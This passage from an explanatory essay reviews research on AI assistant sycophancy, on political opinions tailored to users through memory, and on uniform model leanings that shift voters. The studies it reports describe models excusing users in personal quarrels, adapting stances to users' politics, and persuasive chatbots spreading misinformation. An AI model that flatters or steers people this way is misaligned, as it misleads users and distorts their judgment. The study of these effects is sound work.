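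One set of questions described ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, and each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" The forum's readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model saw either the student's full conversations or a *memory profile*, a summary of them like those that commercial assistants keep. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without any history and the estimated change with it, in percentage points.

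| Model | No history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

This flattery is only partly tailored to the user. How well a model understood the student's personality did not significantly affect how agreeable it was. Some models became more agreeable even after reading unrelated, computer-generated conversations that contained nothing about the user, with a rise of 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the students' histories. So if the retiree loses his temper with his mother and asks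 whether he was wrong, a model with a memory profile may be more likely to excuse him, whatever the profile contains.

The results of the political test looked more like tailoring. Models explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion or taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations matched their own views. Giving a model the student's history made no significant difference on average. But students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher when the model could describe their politics very accurately than when it declined to guess. The test covered only two models, which described the student's politics at least somewhat accurately for 45% and 71% of participants.

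The task also leaves room for legitimate choice, because there are many reasonable tax policies and a model asked to explain just one has to pick it somehow. Picking one the reader would like is less serious than telling the reader that it is the best. Jain and colleagues think that some reflection of a user's perspective may be good in personal advice but inappropriate in political discussion. The care home, where the nurse wants her values to count, and the law on assisted dying differ in the same way.

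Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. Some of these differences would have appeared even without the history, because models vary from one answer to the next. The study can't show how many, because students never compared two explanations that both lacked the history, as CITP's judges in effect did. The sample was also small, and the researchers had to imitate the memory profiles because developers don't expose their memory systems to outside testers.

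Other tests of memory support the worry about flattery. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models and found that user profiles and retrieved memories reduced their scores for avoiding sycophancy by an average of 61.7%. *PersistBench* (2026) found the most sycophantic replies where a memory gave the model an opportunity to validate the user's identity. It also found that how well models avoided sycophancy was only weakly related to how well they used helpful memories. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that an assistant can remember useful things about people without flattering them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

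### Why laboratory shifts are larger

The field audit found a much smaller political effect than the laboratory studies. The studies use different scales, but expressing each gap between left-leaning and right-leaning users as a share of the whole scale allows a rough comparison. In the audit, the gap was 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points on a scale six points long.

| Test | What the model knew about the user | Gap | Share of the scale |
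|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, opinions on news items | A profile of the user's political group | 4.0 to 15.8 points out of 20 | 20% to 79% |
| 8 models, survey questions | A biography that stated the user's ideology | 0.61 to 1.48 points out of 4 | 15% to 37% |
| ChatGPT before the midterms | Whatever it remembered from real use | About 0.17 points out of 6 | About 3% |

The most obvious reason is that every model in the laboratory received clear information about the user's politics just before answering. ChatGPT may have had little information about many participants' politics, since people mostly use assistants for writing, study and household problems. A small average could therefore hide larger changes for a few people. If ChatGPT had clear information about the politics of only one participant in four, and its answers moved 0.4 standard deviations towards those people and not at all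 towards the rest, the average would still be 0.10.

The tasks also differed. Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion, so a model needed some basis for choosing one. CITP asked where candidates stood, what had happened at a rally and how tariffs had affected the country, which leaves less room for opinion. Even when participants asked how to vote, ChatGPT nearly always avoided telling them. This limits how much its verdict can change with the user, but it doesn't limit changes in emphasis.

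Products and bare models differ too. ChatGPT has its own system instructions, and OpenAI has written rules against taking sides by default. Models also vary so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another. GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase in flattery when given real histories, and the two closed models in the biography test changed their answers less than any of the open-weight ones. The audit therefore shows only that laboratory results don't predict the average effect of ChatGPT's memory in one election, not that those results are wrong.

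The audit probably underestimates tailoring in some respects, though. With memory off, ChatGPT could often still see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison leaves out any effect those had. CITP measured answers to set questions, but a user who argues with an assistant for half an hour gives it many more chances to adopt their view. Fu and colleagues expect longer conversations to produce larger shifts than the single exchanges they studied.

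CITP's questions were also written by political scientists, and Democrats and Republicans sent them in the same words. If they had written their own questions, a Democrat might have asked about "undocumented migrants" and a Republican about "illegal immigrants". In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, that difference in wording alone changed every model's answers.

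## What tailored and uniform opinions do to users and public debate

Differences in an assistant's answers matter only if they change what people think or do. If the retiree hears only support for assisted dying, he may grow surer of his view and lose patience with people like the nurse. If the assistant instead tells everyone that the law should change, the nurse may drift towards his view, and so may millions of others. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects, but many of their experiments changed the assistant's praise, tone or aims along with its stance.

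### Agreement on political questions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In one, also described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in a control group, about owning dogs and cats. The gun control chatbots either affirmed the person's views, questioned them, or had no special instructions. Another 1,019 people did a similar test with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

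Affirming chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while questioning ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The remaining experiment, with 1,183 people and three companies' models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's opinion, and others just validated it or disagreed. Opinions hardened mainly because of one-sided facts, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. So an assistant could entrench the retiree's opinion without flattering him, by choosing facts that favour the bill.

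*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) supports this with an experiment on ranked-choice voting. An AI search tool gave participants information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The lean of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

An assistant may have some of these effects without being told to agree. In Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing task, an unmodified GPT model had effects indistinguishable from those of one told to confirm users' guesses. People who used the unmodified model became 5.4 points more confident on average, though hardly any found the rule. Because the task has a right answer, the extra confidence was clearly unjustified, but guessing a number rule is very different from forming a political opinion.

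Agreement may not always polarize people. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes conversations between US partisans and chatbots that seemed to belong to the user's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. Conversations that broke the user's expectations reduced polarization. In these, a chatbot from the other party agreed with the user, or one from the user's own party disagreed. The main comparison combined both kinds, so it can't isolate the effect of agreement. An assistant fitted to the retiree would probably sound like his own side agreeing with him, which is what partisans expect.

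An agreeable chatbot could also affect how people treat each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion with a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or presented both sides. Each person then discussed the topic with someone else. People whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more but trusted it less. Contrary to what critics of echo chambers would predict, those whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with their human partner. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so these results are only suggestive.

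### Agreement in personal advice

The strongest evidence on private questions comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 804 people to imagine being someone in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their actions in the quarrel or agreed with the Reddit users, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

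People who read the endorsement felt about 62% more in the right and were about 28% less willing to make amends. The reply's style had no significant effect on either measure. This test separates the effect of the verdict from the effect of the tone better than most studies do, and its results suggest that a developer can't fix a bad verdict by making the assistant sound less friendly. In another test, it made no significant difference whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

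The effects were smaller when 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives in a live chat. Those who talked to the endorsing model felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

These experiments show that a verdict can change someone's mind, but not that tailoring the verdict does. If an assistant told every user that people in such quarrels were right, the effect on each reader would presumably be the same. Cheng and colleagues could call the endorsement harmful because human consensus was against it. The care home decision has no such consensus, so a nurse who feels more confident after advice that fits her values may have been well advised.

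In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no AI conversations as part of the study. The others had 12 conversations about personal problems with an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. All three versions had the same instructions on tone. The neutral one gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any leftover validation.

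The affirming group came 0.37 points closer than the neutral group, on a seven-point scale, to treating the AI as equal to friends and family for advice. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, become less intellectually humble or feel significantly more certain of their views than the neutral group.

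These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single affirming conversation didn't increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict. So the harm to relationships may be milder than Cheng and colleagues' results suggest, at least over a few weeks. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. An assistant that remembers three years of the retiree's worries about his mother could make him feel much better understood. In MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the researcher Calacci says nobody yet knows the benefits or risks of long interactions with like-minded models.

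### Praise gives the game away

People can discount an opinion if they realise that the assistant has fitted it to them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this by having 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinion or kept giving both sides, and either praised them or stayed neutral. All four versions drew on the same background information, but the adapting ones emphasised whatever supported the user's opinion.

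| How authentic the chatbot seemed (out of 7) | Adapted to the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without praise | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot praised people, adapting its opinions to theirs made it seem less authentic, and some participants complained of a "yes man". But when it didn't praise them, adapting made it seem more authentic. One man thought a plain-spoken chatbot had agreed with him because he was making good points, not because its designers had programmed it to agree.

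Participants' attitudes to driverless cars didn't change significantly overall. When the chatbots didn't praise users, 73% of people kept or strengthened their initial view after talking to the adapting chatbot, compared with 57% after talking to the balanced one. But the average change was slightly larger with the balanced chatbot, so this is weak evidence that adapting entrenched people's views.

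The evidence on trust is more worrying for defenders of tailoring. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw affirming chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. These results suggest that the most influential tailored assistant would be a calm one that doesn't flatter users. Removing flattery, as developers have been trying to do, could make any remaining tailoring harder to notice.

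### One lean for everybody

A uniform opinion can also change minds, even if the assistant isn't instructed to persuade. Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had US voters talk about politics with several left-leaning models before the 2024 election. According to Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, the models were instructed only to hold a conversation and include their "own subjective thoughts". People across the political spectrum became more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. However, the models volunteered opinions, which a reticent assistant wouldn't do.

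*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports a later randomized experiment in which voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. This shift is larger than the earlier figure and at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising. Voters who followed the news or knew language models well moved no less than others. The paper also compared 43 models with legislators, judges and ordinary voters, and found that the models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on some topics offset opposite positions on others.

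That is the closest available test of what happens when an assistant has the same political lean with every user. It also suggests that developers shouldn't rely on an overall score to judge an assistant's political balance. A model that leans left on healthcare and right on crime may score as centrist overall, but a voter who asks it only about healthcare gets only left-leaning answers.

Deliberate persuasion can have larger effects, though it is weaker evidence about ordinary use. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the US, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew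 that the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might produce different results (Nature Asia, 2025).

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive chatbots didn't need to cater to each person's beliefs. They gave the most information, and also the most misinformation. A company could therefore try to influence an election by sending everyone much the same arguments, and a ban on tailoring would do little to stop it.

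People can also absorb an opinion from an assistant while using it for another task. Song and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side were more likely to adopt that side's position. If the retiree asks for help with a letter about assisted dying, the suggested wording could sway him even if the assistant never states an opinion.

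Stray warns that such shifts alone don't prove that an assistant is biased. People sometimes ought to change their minds, and if one side has better arguments, a fair account of them will move readers towards it. A developer could train a model to leave everyone's voting intentions unchanged, but the model might then hide information or lie to stop people from changing their minds. It is better to ask whether the assistant persuaded the nurse with a good argument or by leaving something out.

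None of this shows that AI makes opinions more alike. If every voter moves 3.5 points in the same direction, they disagree as much as before. Opinions converge only if people who start further from the assistant's view move further towards it.

Some people may even move away from the chatbot's view. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes chatbots that gave everyone the same accurate facts, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. The framing consistently backfired when it clashed with people's values. But Hruschka and Appel (2026) found in two experiments with 1,035 people that chatbots that argued against participants' most polarized views made those views less polarized. The results on voters also mostly show movement towards the chatbot's side, so backfire is probably the exception. It could depend on whether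 people must give up a value to accept an argument or just look at an issue differently.

### Two camps

A simple calculation shows how the two harms differ. Suppose equal numbers of people oppose and support assisted dying. On a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), opponents average *a* = 30 and supporters average *b* = 70. Once a month, everyone talks to an assistant and moves a tenth of the way from their own opinion towards the stance they hear. If opponents hear stance *s_a*, supporters hear *s_b* and *k* = 0.1, then

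$$\text{new gap} = (1-k)(b-a) + k\,(s_b - s_a)$$

$$\text{new average} = (1-k)\,\frac{a+b}{2} + k\,\frac{s_a+s_b}{2}$$

The table gives invented results after one month. It treats a balanced account as a stance of 50.

| What the assistant conveys | Opponents | Supporters | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 to opponents, 90 to supporters | 28 | 72 | 44 | 50 |
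| 80 to everyone | 35 | 71 | 36 | 53 |
| A balanced account to everyone | 32 | 68 | 36 | 50 |
| 80 to everyone, but opponents move 2 points away | 28 | 71 | 43 | 49.5 |

Tailored opinions push users' views further apart without changing the average view. A uniform opinion shifts the average and brings users' views closer together, but if it backfires among users who disagree with it, it divides people almost as much as tailoring does.

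Under the formula, tailoring widens the gap only if the assistant's two stances are further apart than the users' own opinions. An assistant that repeated each camp's average view would leave the gap at 40, although its users might become more certain. ChatGPT's answers to the two parties' supporters differed by only about 3% of the scale in the audit before the midterms. If the assistant in this example conveyed 48.5 to opponents and 51.5 to supporters, the gap would shrink to 36.3, nearly as much as under a uniform stance.

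That reassuring result depends on people moving towards the stance they hear. If one-sided facts instead push people further in the direction they already lean, even slightly favouring each user's side would widen the gap. The results on political extremity make this plausible.

The results also depend heavily on whether the effects last. If none of the movement fades, the tailored gap will be 69 and the uniform average 72 after a year. If two-thirds of the movement fades between conversations, roughly the rate at which deliberate persuasion wore off, the gap will level off at about 46 and the average at about 54. Short experiments can't distinguish a small, stable effect from one that builds up.

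On current evidence, a political lean shared across all users seems a larger risk than political opinions tailored to each user. An assistant's answers differ little between Democrats and Republicans, and any lean in the model reaches both groups. For personal advice, the better-documented danger is that the assistant tells users they were right. But much of that agreement isn't tailored to anyone's values, since some models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that contained nothing about the user.

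### What people choose and what they want

People often choose the assistant that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the political experiments, people also preferred affirming chatbots to disagreeable ones.

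This seems to conflict with Hall's survey, in which both Republicans and Democrats liked neutral political answers most. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Hall's respondents judged written answers to general questions, while the people who chose affirmation had just described their own troubles. The political experiments compared affirmation with disagreement, which is less appealing than balance. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports that balanced news chatbots can earn the trust of people of varying ideologies, including those with strong conspiracy beliefs.

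What people want also changes once a conversation begins. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people said what support they would want with a personal problem. They wanted emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from either. However, people who talked to an affirming AI felt it gave them more emotional support than a neutral one did, and no more information. A user may go to an assistant for facts about care homes and keep coming back because it makes him feel understood.

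A developer therefore can't settle the question by counting which replies people pick. None of these studies tested whether people would want the assistant to give their neighbour the opposite opinion because the neighbour has different values, which is the most relevant question. Researchers could ask people this separately about assisted dying and the care home, then ask again after showing them two such replies side by side. Many people might accept tailored advice about their mother's care but not tailored opinions about assisted dying law.

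### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared tailored, uniform and withheld opinions directly. Ibrahim and colleagues, Sun and Wang, and Song and colleagues all compared a chatbot that sided with its users with one that stayed balanced, but none of them included a chatbot that gave everyone the same opinion. The studies of voters tested a lean that didn't depend on the user, but not one fitted to each user.

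If an assistant tells every user that it supports assisted dying, supporters read the same reply they would get from an assistant that tailors its opinions, and only opponents read a different one. So in a single conversation, an assistant with a uniform opinion agrees with some users and disagrees with others. Existing experiments have measured the effects of both, so researchers can already estimate part of the effect on users.

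That estimate leaves out what happens when users learn how the assistant forms its opinions. It also leaves out people who change their minds and find that the assistant has changed with them, and neighbours who compare what they have heard. To capture these effects, researchers could randomly divide people into five groups:

- an assistant that favours whichever side the user favoured at the start, and follows any later change of mind;
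- an assistant that tells everyone the law should change;
- an assistant that tells everyone it should not;
- an assistant that gives everyone both sides and no verdict;
- an assistant that discusses only unrelated subjects.

Two uniform groups let the researchers separate the effect of consistency from the appeal of one particular opinion. All the assistants should use the same model, tone and pool of verified facts, with no praise and no instruction to persuade. The researchers should tell half the people in each of the first four groups how their assistant decides what to say, with a sentence such as "This assistant adapts its opinion to yours." Comparing them with the other half would show whether disclosure makes tailoring harmless.

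The conversations should continue weekly for six months, with a final survey three months after they end. Ideally, participants would join in pairs who disagree, such as colleagues or relatives, and discuss the subject with each other once a month. The main outcomes would be the average opinion, the gap between the camps and the spread within each. Researchers should also measure certainty, factual knowledge, trust in the assistant and willingness to keep talking to the other side. A good test of understanding is whether people can state their opponents' case in words the opponents accept.

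To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 1,570 people in each. If 16% drop out, as in the AI groups of the three-week study, it must recruit about 1,860 per group, or 9,300 across five groups. A six-month study would probably lose more people, and it would need a still larger sample if paired participants influence each other. An existing project could supply part of the design. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes plans to give people AI tools with different levels of sycophancy and measure how far their opinions shift.

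A version about care homes would need to measure different outcomes. The nurse and the retiree have different mothers and different values, so it wouldn't be a failure if their opinions moved apart. Some months after the decision, researchers should ask whether users still think it was right, whether the advice reflected what they cared about, and whether their mothers agreed.

The political version would expose thousands of people to one-sided opinions for half a year. The researchers should therefore choose a question that won't be voted on soon, and give every participant the balanced account at the end.
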